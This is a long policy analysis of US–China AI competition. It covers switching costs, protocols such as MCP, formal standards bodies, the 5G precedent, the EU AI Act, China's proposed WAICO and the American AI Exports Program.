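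Stored memory gives people a different reason to stay. ChatGPT and other chatbots can remember a user's job, family and earlier projects, which the user would have to explain again to a new chatbot. This is a switching cost and not a network effect, because the memory grows with one person's use and doesn't improve when others join. It could keep existing users without drawing new ones to the largest service. A user can also ask a chatbot to write down what it remembers and paste the result into another, so switching may be easy.

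Distribution through existing products probably matters more, because a person who already has a good enough AI model in an email program may never look for a better one. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) compares OpenAI with Netscape, whose web browser surprised Microsoft in the 1990s. According to the article's summary, carried by PYMNTS (2026), Microsoft and later Google responded by using the reach of their other products. Microsoft put its browser into Windows, and Google has put Gemini into its search engine and office software.

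The summary also notes that computing costs limit this strategy. The supplier pays for computing each time someone uses an AI model, whereas an extra copy of a browser cost Microsoft almost nothing. Giving AI away to hundreds of millions of people is therefore expensive, and the cost grows as people use it more. Google can bear this cost for longer than a startup can, so it slows a large company down but doesn't stop it.

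### Tools, agents and applications

Lock-in is more likely in the software that people use every day. A company that uses an AI agent has to connect it to email, files and customer records, decide what it may do on its own, and test it on real work. Replacing the agent means repeating much of this. But if the agent's software works with several models, the company may be able to switch models without repeating as much work. The agent's maker then keeps the customer, while the model's developer can quickly lose the business.

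Rhodium Group sees the same pattern in business software sold by subscription, where American companies lead by a wide margin. Their customers already depend on programs for accounting, sales or personnel, and increasingly get AI through them. The software company chooses the default model, so it may gain bargaining power over model developers. Some American products already use Chinese models for their AI features, so an American company can have loyal customers for its software while a Chinese developer supplies the model.

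This source of lock-in may weaken as well. AI programming tools have made it much cheaper for a company to write its own replacement for subscription software. Rhodium Group thinks Chinese developers could benefit, because their models are cheap and China has few established software companies to protect. A large company won't casually replace its payroll system, but the same tools can help it move old records and rules into a competitor's product. If they do, AI is lowering switching costs throughout the software industry, which makes it harder for any ecosystem to win by size alone.

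### One company or one country

David Sacks rejected the idea that one company was taking over. In a post on X in August 2025, less than three weeks after the Plan came out, he called the situation "Goldilocks". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes him as saying that five major American companies were "vigorously competing" on the best models and that the country had so far avoided a monopoly. He expected open models to offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and applications built for particular jobs to capture much of the value. He added that the situation could change.

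This view is compatible with the Plan, because the White House wants America to dominate and has not asked for one American company to do so. If five American companies each had 16% of a market, the country would have Sacks's 80% and no company would be close to a monopoly. Sacks argued that their rivalry helps America win. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warns that a few established companies could stifle American innovation and weaken the country's position against China if they extend their market power. The AI Now Institute argues that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a nation competitive.

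But if no single company dominates, network effects can't easily explain why a country would. They arise between products that work together, whatever country those products come from. A company that uses Claude gains nothing from a stranger's use of Gemini just because both are American, and a Chinese model that runs on Nvidia chips benefits from CUDA as much as an American model does. In the example with two ecosystems, both countries' models would get the same bonus from Nvidia's large share, and customers would choose between them on quality and price. America's combined share of the model market therefore isn't self-reinforcing the way Facebook's share of social media might be.

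*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, takes the opposing view that the contest between the United States and China has a single winner. It describes near monopolies at every layer of the stack and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two countries. Dutch and Taiwanese companies do hold near monopolies in advanced lithography and chip manufacturing, but their position helps the United States because their governments have mostly cooperated with it. The competition in AI models that Sacks described is hard to reconcile with a near monopoly.

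The argument for lock-in by country is stronger when one country supplies several layers. Rhodium Group expects China's government to try to turn the popularity of its free models into demand for Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centers. A factory could stop using a Chinese model in an afternoon, but it would have far more trouble if the model controlled Chinese robots over a Chinese wireless network and one supplier maintained all of it. An American package of chips, cloud services and software could bind a customer in the same way.

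Government rules could also make nationality matter more. Today the American and Chinese ecosystems overlap. If Washington and Beijing each made their country's products incompatible with the other's, developers would have to choose which ecosystem to write for, and more of them would choose the larger one. The market would then be much closer to the one the Plan assumes, where the ecosystems are separate and the larger one has an advantage.

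## How an ecosystem's size turns into global standards

If the country with the largest AI ecosystem wrote the rules that every supplier followed, it would have power over customers even if they could easily switch to another ecosystem. The White House says in the Plan that the country with the largest ecosystem will set global standards, but not what kind. Officials have used the word loosely. When Sacks proposed his 80% test, he also said he wanted the American stack to be widely adopted and "become the standard", CIO Dive reported, which mostly means that he wanted it to be popular. The third pillar of the Plan, in the copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls on the government to spread American AI systems, hardware "and standards" around the world, which treats standards as another product.

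### Four kinds of standard

"Global standards" could mean common technical practices, the documents that standards committees publish, laws, or the political values in a model's answers. Different people decide each of these, and having a large ecosystem helps more with some than with others.

| Kind of standard | Who decides | How a large ecosystem helps | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De facto standard | Developers and customers, by using it | Directly, because users attract more users | The Model Context Protocol |
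| Formal standard | Members of a standards organization | Indirectly, by paying for experts and drafts | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems |
| Legal rule | Legislatures and regulators | Little, because the power comes from control over a market | The European Union's AI Act |
| Values built into a model | The developer, within its government's rules | Directly, as long as people use the model unchanged | Refusals to discuss banned topics |

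Engineers may bring a common practice to a committee, which publishes it as a formal standard, and a government may then write that standard into law. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard that few companies follow today can become compulsory later.

### Protocols and file formats

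An AI agent is of little use to an office until it can read the calendar, search files and update customer records. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with a tool, so ten applications and 1,000 tools could need 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and tool only has to support the protocol, which takes 1,010 implementations.

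Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a small program called a server, which sends the AI application a list of the actions the tool offers and the information each one requires. The model picks an action from the list, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result for the model to use. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google followed within weeks. Alibaba and Baidu support it too. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

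The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly supports the Plan's claim, because an American company wrote it and other large American companies helped it spread. But OpenAI, the developer with the largest audience, adopted a protocol written by a smaller rival. MCP is also free for anyone to use, so it connects Chinese models to American software as easily as American ones.

The format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models is a better example of how an ecosystem's size can create a standard. It became a de facto standard because so many developers had already written programs for OpenAI. DeepSeek then made its own service accept the same format, which is one reason developers can switch between models, including away from OpenAI's, with so little work.

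Some de facto standards come from people with no large ecosystem behind them. Many people who run open-weight models on their own computers use GGUF, a file format from a project started by the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov. The format works for both Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

### Open-weight models as a starting point

The White House had practical reasons for suggesting that open-weight models could become standards. Startups can use an open model without depending on one supplier. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data they can't send to an outside company, and scientists need the weights for some experiments.

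An open-weight model becomes a kind of standard when other developers build on it. A company that wants a model for Indonesian contracts can take a general one, train it further on contracts and build its software around the result. Its engineers learn the quirks of that model family, so the family's next version is the easiest upgrade. The more than 180,000 modified versions of Qwen suggest that Alibaba has been very successful at getting developers to build on its models.

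The original developer has little control over what others do with its model. Alibaba can't take back a model that people have downloaded, and the license on most Qwen models lets them change it and sell the result. Developers can also switch to a different model. Llama was their usual starting point in 2023 and 2024, but many moved to Qwen when it became the better choice.

A popular open model could have more influence if it also affected which chips people buy. If Chinese developers tuned their free models to run best on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, users would have a reason to buy Chinese hardware, which is harder to replace than a model.

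### From proposal to formal standard

Most of the formal international standards relevant to AI come from three organizations: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In December 2023, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI produced ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage the AI systems it builds or uses.

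The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one for each country. The joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026) take a new standard through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A national body or another authorized group proposes the standard, usually with a first draft, and nominates a project leader. Two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must approve. At least five of them must also nominate experts, or four in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members. The ballot normally lasts 12 weeks.
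2. **Drafting.** A working group of experts writes the text. ISO expects them to act independently and not as national delegates.
3. **Committee.** National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee revises the draft until its chair judges that the members have reached consensus.
4. **Enquiry.** All national members of the organization may vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
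5. **Approval.** If the committee makes technical changes after that vote, the members usually vote again, for six weeks on a final draft, under the same two conditions.

The committee can reach consensus without unanimity. The chair must hear any important group that keeps objecting and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but the group has no veto. The chair's judgment and the project leader's work on the text therefore matter a great deal.

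The two voting conditions make it fairly easy to block a draft. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 22 in favor and eight against. The draft has 73% support, which meets the first condition, but 27% of the votes are negative, so it fails the second. If ten other countries also vote in favor, the negative share drops to 20% and the draft passes. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons.

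A country that supplied 80% of the world's computing power would have one vote, the same as a country that supplied none. To win a vote, it would need the support of many countries that are only customers, either its own or its competitors'.

Size does help in the earlier steps, because rich companies can pay engineers to write drafts and attend meetings for years. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) counted participants in the World Wide Web Consortium, where companies and other organizations develop standards for websites. Half of the representatives in its chartered groups came from 20 of the 397 organizations. Apart from invited experts, the four largest delegations belonged to makers of major browsers, and American organizations had the most representatives. A large delegation can defend a proposal at length and make it look widely supported, but these counts don't show whose proposals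 won.

A company's nationality is also a poor guide to its place in these committees, since a multinational can take part through several countries. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, but the subcommittee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei when he took the post.

The ITU gives governments and companies different roles. *About AAP* describes the faster of its approval processes, which begins when a study group agrees that a draft is mature enough. Governments and member companies then normally have four weeks to comment. If they raise problems, the group's experts try to resolve them, and a further review of about three weeks may follow before approval. An ITU circular (2023) limits this process to texts without policy or regulatory implications. Other texts go through a slower, traditional process in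 which governments have the final say, and a single government's objection at the last meeting can stop approval. Even a company with enormous sales would therefore need government support to pass a standard on a subject such as surveillance.

The usual ballots and comment periods at ISO and IEC add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting, and a project can run for three years before the organizations cancel it automatically. By comparison, Anthropic's main rivals adopted MCP in less than five months. Under the directives, committees are supposed to cancel or change a project if companies are likely to settle on another solution first. Because AI moves so fast, committees will often be deciding whether to endorse what developers already use.

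### The 5G precedent

American officials often point to telecommunications as a warning. When Kratsios discussed the Plan at CSIS, he brought up Huawei within ten minutes, according to Kharon, a company that researches security and trade risks. But 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, involved two contests, as companies negotiated over a shared technical specification and competed to sell equipment that followed it.

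*Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) explains that the ITU issued the requirements for 5G in 2015 and left the detailed design to 3GPP, a consortium that relies on technical proposals from companies. According to *6G* (2024), seven standards organizations from North America, Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and India now belong to 3GPP as partners, along with more than 850 companies and other organizations. Members normally decide by consensus, but if they vote, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

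A 2016 dispute over 5G shows how much influence Huawei had. Mobile networks add extra data to each message so that the receiver can correct errors. Huawei wanted 5G to do this with polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had invented, while the American chip designer Qualcomm and others favored an older method called LDPC. Neither country controlled the result. The members chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the control signals that manage each connection. Companies also didn't always vote with others from their country. Lenovo, another Chinese company, had supported LDPC at an earlier stage, and people in China later accused it of disloyalty.

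Huawei did better in the contest to sell equipment. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* attributes this to a home market with more than four times as many mobile users as America's. The Chinese government limited competition there, which let Huawei and ZTE grow large and subsidize sales abroad. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the United States had no company that could supply a complete and secure 5G network.

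Price mattered at least as much as the specification. An article from Carnegie Mellon University argues that Washington's security warnings won sympathy in developing countries but didn't help them pay for more expensive equipment, and that many had already installed good enough Chinese networks before the bans came. Huawei also survived the restrictions. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the company is more innovative now than before the United States tried to cut off its suppliers.

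Patents connect the two contests because, if a standard requires a patented method, everyone who makes compatible equipment needs a license. ISO, IEC and the ITU ask the patent holder to promise reasonable terms that don't discriminate between customers, but leave the price to private negotiation. These terms can still shut competitors out. *From 2G TO 3G* reports that in the 1990s many companies could not enter the market for GSM, the European system that became the world's leading second-generation standard, because royalties were too high and too many patent owners demanded payment.

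Declared patents are an unreliable measure of who won in 5G, because companies declare their own and many turn out not to be essential to the standard. Huawei has declared more 5G patents than any other company, which is often cited as proof that China won, but Qualcomm earns far more from licensing. Qualcomm's licensing business, which doesn't depend on selling complete networks, took in about $5.6 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, about nine times the roughly $630 million Huawei earned from licensing patents in 2024. The gap partly reflects Qualcomm's income from older generations of mobile technology and Huawei's use of its patents to bargain for access to other companies' inventions.

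Huawei's size helped it pay for the engineers, research and patents that gave it influence over 5G. This supports a weaker version of the Plan's claim, in which a large ecosystem gives a country more influence over standards that other countries also help write. China's gain in telecommunications came mainly from selling equipment, which it could have sold even if the standard had contained fewer Chinese ideas.

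### How AI differs from 5G

A phone has to follow the 5G specification exactly or it can't connect to the network. AI models mostly exchange text, images and code, and a program can convert one company's request format into another's. A developer that ignores a popular AI protocol loses some convenience, but its model still works. The owner of an AI standard therefore has a harder time excluding a competitor than the owner of a 5G standard does.

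AI also has no close equivalent of the patents that everyone must license to build a 5G phone. Companies keep their best methods secret and publish others for free. Anthropic earns no royalties from MCP. The nearest equivalent is Nvidia's CUDA software, a de facto standard that earns Nvidia money by tying customers to its chips.

AI models can also change faster than mobile networks. The ITU issued its requirements for 3G, 4G and 5G in 1999, 2008 and 2015, and operators keep their equipment for years, while a developer can replace an AI model several times a year. The comparison with 5G works better for data centers and for public services built around one supplier's system, because a government that has paid for those will be slow to replace them. It therefore matters who sells the first system, whether or not the seller also sets a standard.

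### Political values in models

A model can also spread the political rules of its developer's country. Chinese regulations from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A foreign school or newspaper that uses such a model unchanged adopts some of those limits without any treaty or committee vote.

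CAISI's tests of Chinese models also cover censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, as the Plan requested. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. That count depends on which statements CAISI judged misleading, but few outside observers doubt that Chinese models censor political topics.

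Market size matters because most people keep the default settings, so the developer of a model with a billion users chooses the first answer they see. Open weights weaken that power because others can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. An open Chinese model can therefore become a technical standard abroad while its users remove its political slant, provided they know what to look for and can afford the retraining.

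The American government also wants to influence models' values. The Plan recommends that federal agencies buy leading language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". It recommends removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk. These measures work through public contracts and official advice, and the White House doesn't claim the power to censor private models. But they give other governments a reason to doubt that an American model would be politically neutral.

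### The European Union's rules

The European Union (EU) is the clearest exception to the claim that the largest AI ecosystem sets the standards. No European developer approaches the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, but the EU has about 450 million people whom foreign companies want as customers. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who offers an AI system or model there, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Any developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for breaking these rules.

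Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply with its AI Act. A developer that earned $2 billion a year in Europe, for example, would rather spend $50 million on compliance than leave and lose that revenue, even if it disliked the rules. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

A European rule spreads further if companies can't limit their compliance to Europe. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so the record of training data it makes for European regulators also covers the model it sells elsewhere. But a company can comply with the AI Act's ban on most systems that try to read workers' emotions by switching the feature off in Europe and still selling it everywhere else.

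Companies can also hold products back. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a Llama model that handled images, citing uncertainty about regulation. Such decisions limit Europe's power, because a region with few strong AI developers of its own loses more when foreign ones stay away. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. American companies and officials had also been pressing for looser rules. A large AI ecosystem can thus influence another government's law, though the EU still decides what its own law says.

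### Two plans for international bodies

In a chapter on countering Chinese influence, the White House complains that the UN, the ITU, the G7 and other organizations have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Companies including ZTE did propose such standards at the ITU in the late 2010s. The chapter recommends only that the State and Commerce departments use America's position in these bodies to argue for innovation and American values and against authoritarian influence. It sets no targets for committee posts, experts or money.

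Critics have questioned whether the rest of American policy helps the country shape global standards. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the Plan's attention to international bodies but observed that the White House described partners mainly as potential customers or as obstacles to American controls. That is a handicap in organizations where each country has a vote. An article in Tech Policy Press called the administration's attitude to such bodies inconsistent and possibly hostile, and argued that this neglected part of the Plan was central to the diplomatic contest with China.

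China released its 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) three days after the American plan. It calls for wide international participation, supports the ITU, ISO and IEC by name, and urges industry to help speed up standards for security, ethics and particular industries. ANSI (2025) highlighted this passage on standards for its American members. Other points call for a unified system of standards for computing power, measures of AI's energy and water use, and ways for countries to recognize each other's safety assessments. The plan names the UN as the main channel for global governance and repeatedly offers help to developing countries.

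The Chinese government also proposed a new international organization that day. It hoped the body would coordinate members' development strategies, rules and technical standards, according to *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) by CGTN, China's state broadcaster. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) noted that WAICO is outside the UN system, even though China supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

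WAICO has grown since, but it has barely begun. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European office that follows standards in China, listed 37 members by August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and cited a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population. China's legislature approved the treaty establishing WAICO on November 6, 2026, in a decision that Beijing Daily published as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to approve it.

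The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect, according to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). It gives WAICO the tasks of aligning technical standards, encouraging a shared open-source ecosystem and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. Members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of those voting. Magliveras thinks WAICO could become influential because the UN's own AI initiatives can't produce binding law, but he warns that its future will be in doubt if few signatories ratify.

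Most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, and SESEC considers it an open question whether they will shape the rules together or adopt Chinese-led standards. They could matter sooner as voters in other standards bodies. In the ISO example above, eight countries were enough to block a draft that 22 supported, so a group that agreed on its positions in Shanghai could influence a close vote. But WAICO's published tasks don't commit its members to vote together, and countries such as Brazil and Indonesia also buy American technology.

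The United States has mostly relied on its companies. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that America rejected international bodies' attempts to centralize control of AI. In February 2026 CAISI started an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, which also aims at American leadership in international standards bodies. By late 2026 American companies' protocols were in use worldwide, with little support from a formal coalition of governments. China had members for a new organization that had not yet produced any standards.

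### When a large market isn't enough

China's huge home market was not enough to get two of its wireless technologies adopted worldwide. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security method for Wi-Fi. It suspended the requirement after the United States objected, and in 2006 members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI in favor of the method that the rest of the industry already used. The ITU did accept TD-SCDMA, a Chinese design for third-generation mobile networks, in 2000, and China Mobile, the operator with the most subscribers in the world, later built a national network with it. But other countries had a good alternative, and hardly any of them adopted TD-SCDMA.

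These cases also count against an American version of the same hope. A country gains lasting power from a standard when others have no good alternative and the owner can charge for it or exclude rivals. CUDA comes close to meeting those conditions, as the GSM patents did. American companies have set other AI standards without gaining such power, because they gave the protocols away or competitors copied them.

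Large American AI companies have supported MCP, although Katz and Shapiro's theory suggests that a market leader would resist a shared protocol. Each company wants its models to work with as many tools as possible, and none is large enough to make toolmakers write for it alone. Chinese developers also benefit because the protocol lets their models work with software that customers already own.

Both countries can therefore use the same connectors, file formats and methods for measuring energy use while they compete for customers, as Huawei and Qualcomm do with 5G. The two countries might also share tests for dangerous abilities, though each government would have to trust results that the other could have an interest in distorting. They are least likely to agree on standards that involve a political choice, such as what data a facial recognition system should store about the people it identifies.

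## Exporting the American stack while withholding chips from China

The federal government tries to enlarge the American AI ecosystem mainly by helping companies sell abroad. On the day the White House released the Plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. The administration also decides who may buy the best chips, because the same chips that tie foreign customers to American suppliers could help Chinese developers catch up.

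### How the export program works

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program through Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The program is meant to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Companies form consortia that can each supply everything an AI service needs, then ask the Commerce Department to designate their packages for government support.

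A package must cover five layers. The table gives the rules from *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the notice with which the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration opened the first round. "Countries of concern" is a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | Examples | Nationality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, networking, cloud services | At least 51% American content by value is presumed to be enough |
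| Data | Tools for preparing and labeling data | No supplier based in or controlled by a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | The model's owner must be at least 51% American, with some exceptions |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
| Applications | Software for health care, farming or government | Same as for data |

An American company with experience abroad must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". The hardware rule counts value from American manufacturing, so packages built around chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan may not meet it. If such chips made up 60% of the hardware's value and counted as foreign, the package would miss the 51% threshold even if all the other hardware was American. Commerce can still accept or reject a package whether or not it meets the threshold.

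The rule for models is looser when the weights are open. A consortium can offer a foreign open-weight model if an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. It can't offer a Chinese one, even though American companies use Qwen and Kimi in their own products. A foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models only as a "National Champion Enterprise", and only in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral supplying the model for a package sold in France, with American partners supplying the chips and other layers.

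The Secretary of Commerce chooses the packages after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. Commerce will designate any package it finds to be in the national interest, with no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. The strongest candidates target markets where American diplomacy could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. GPPi warns that this broad discretion leaves room for cronyism, and notes that Commerce didn't say which countries it wants to reach first.

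Designated packages go on what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page calls a "menu" for foreign buyers. American officials introduce the companies behind them to foreign governments and lobby on their behalf. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip exports, prioritizes their applications. Other agencies can offer loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which covers losses such as a foreign government seizing a project. Designation doesn't guarantee any of this support, and the companies still have to win the customer.

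Much of the financing would come from the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that lends to foreign buyers of American goods. The bank launched an initiative called ExportAI on May 21, 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the bank's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion, but IFP, a Washington think tank, says the program's financial resources are far too small to support American companies everywhere. Both can be accurate because the unused capacity is the amount the bank may still legally lend, not money set aside for AI, and every loan has to meet the bank's usual credit standards.

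### From the first call to 33 consortia

The program started slowly. Commerce asked for public comments in October 2025 but did not open the call for proposals until April 1, 2026, more than eight months after Trump's order. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on June 30, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former Commerce officials told Politico that the department had expected far more, according to GPPi.

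On November 16, 2026, Commerce designated 33 consortia, about two months later than its own timetable implied. According to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), 19 companies lead the consortia, and several lead more than one. The 19 include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake.

The software company Salesforce also leads a consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package of AI agents that run on Salesforce's cloud system and use either Salesforce's models or other companies'. Informatica, another Salesforce product, manages the customer's data. The package is mostly business software with AI added, so a "full stack" doesn't have to include a new data center. Commerce had said it would interpret the five layers broadly.

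A second route opened on November 30 for companies that already have a particular deal in mind. They can form "on-demand" consortia, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. For example, a port authority that already rents computing power could buy just the model and the software for scheduling ships. This suits customers who prefer to mix suppliers, but it weakens the original idea of selling the whole stack together.

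By then the program was called the American SI Exports Program. Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in official language, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The office that receives the proposals is now called the National SI Center. Officials now call AI chips "SI chips", but the label does not mean that a system surpasses human intelligence.

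### Pax Silica

The State Department separately runs Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other goods AI depends on. Germany and the EU joined in June 2026. In August the department said it wanted to commit up to $50 million to a system of digital credentials that record where these goods come from, so that they can pass through ports faster. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the first trial will be with Panama's ports and customs authorities. About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through the Panama Canal.

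Pax Silica treats other countries as suppliers, while the export program mostly treats them as customers. GPPi contrasts Pax Silica's language of partnership with the export program's message to "buy American". The United States needs both kinds of relationship with some of the same governments, because its chips depend on foreign factories and machines.

### What has been sold

No sale under the export program appears to have been announced by early December 2026. The first packages had been on offer for less than three weeks, and IANS stressed that selection gives a consortium access to government support but not an export contract.

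The largest documented commitments are chip deals that the administration negotiated directly with governments in the Persian Gulf. The announcements during Trump's May 2025 visit to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates included a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

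A much larger authorization followed on November 23, 2026, allowing exports to Qatar of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are. Because these are upper limits, Qatar may order or receive fewer chips.

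If Qatar took all 300,000 chips and each counted as one H100, they would equal less than 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Newer chips are several times as powerful as an H100, so the share could be higher, although the world total is also growing quickly. All of the chips would count as American by designer and Qatari by location, and up to two thirds might still count as American by owner.

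### Deals that industry would make anyway

An export program can help American companies sell abroad without enlarging the American AI ecosystem. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration must use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Suppose the Export-Import Bank finances a data center in Japan that an American cloud company was already going to build. The company gets a cheaper project, but the ecosystem is no larger than it would have been. The same loan would add a customer if it led a Kenyan health ministry to buy American AI instead of a Chinese model on Huawei chips.

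Other analysts share this concern. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that public money go to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver (CNAS 2025). It suggested concentrating on "swing markets", where companies invest less than a country's strategic importance would justify. In *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, the newsletter writer consensusdrift expects consortia to drift toward easy markets instead. GPPi adds that American AI companies' existing sales channels seem to work well, so the government may claim credit for deals it did not cause.

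The eligibility rules increase this risk. An anchor member must have experience selling abroad, so the best-qualified companies are often those that need the least help. Salesforce, for instance, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Applicants on the new single-deal route already have a customer in mind.

Such a deal can still fail for lack of a loan or an export license, and then the government's help would matter. Commerce's stated preference for markets with Chinese competition would also favor the right deals, if it is applied strictly. But officials may count an easy sale to Japan as a success too. DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) observed that the administration has little room for new spending and has relied largely on export promotion to support American companies, and such a sale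 does support them. A more useful measure for the Plan's purpose would be the number of contracts American companies won against a Chinese bid, which Commerce has not published.

### The case for selling now, and the buyers' worries

The administration argues that America should export its AI stack while its chips are still ahead. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025), Sacks estimated that Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, and said America would regret not saturating world demand "while we have this market to ourselves". The Plan, in the copy archived by AGORA, calls a failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error".

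The argument resembles Arthur's model of lock-in and, like that model, fits data centers best. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the program, makes the same point about public services. It argues that a country that builds its hospitals and power grid on American AI also adopts American privacy and security standards, and that the choice becomes "nearly impossible to reverse".

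Foreign buyers have reason to hesitate before adopting the American stack. GPPi points out that Washington could require a country to buy the whole stack to get restricted chips, or threaten to withhold access to AI during trade talks. Access can also stop suddenly, as it did in 2026 when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, which it later lifted. A foreign hospital that depended on one of those models would have had to find another at short notice.

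Officials have tried to answer this worry. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Kratsios promised the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". "Sovereign" suggests that the buyer would be in control, but the program's rules don't stop Washington from restricting a model or chip after the sale.

Confidential computing solves part of the problem. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even the cloud company cannot read it. CNAS (2026) found at least two American cloud companies offering this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. Because it costs more than ordinary cloud computing, CNAS suggested that the export program help pay the difference for sensitive uses such as health care.

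Confidential computing protects a customer's secrets but doesn't guarantee continued service. If Washington ordered the cloud company to leave, the customer would lose access to the encrypted system too. An open-weight model on the customer's own machines protects better against a cutoff, because nobody can withdraw it remotely. Chinese developers offer many such models, which helps explain their appeal to governments that worry about dependence. American consortia can also include open-weight models, so the program could compete for these governments if enough good American ones were available.

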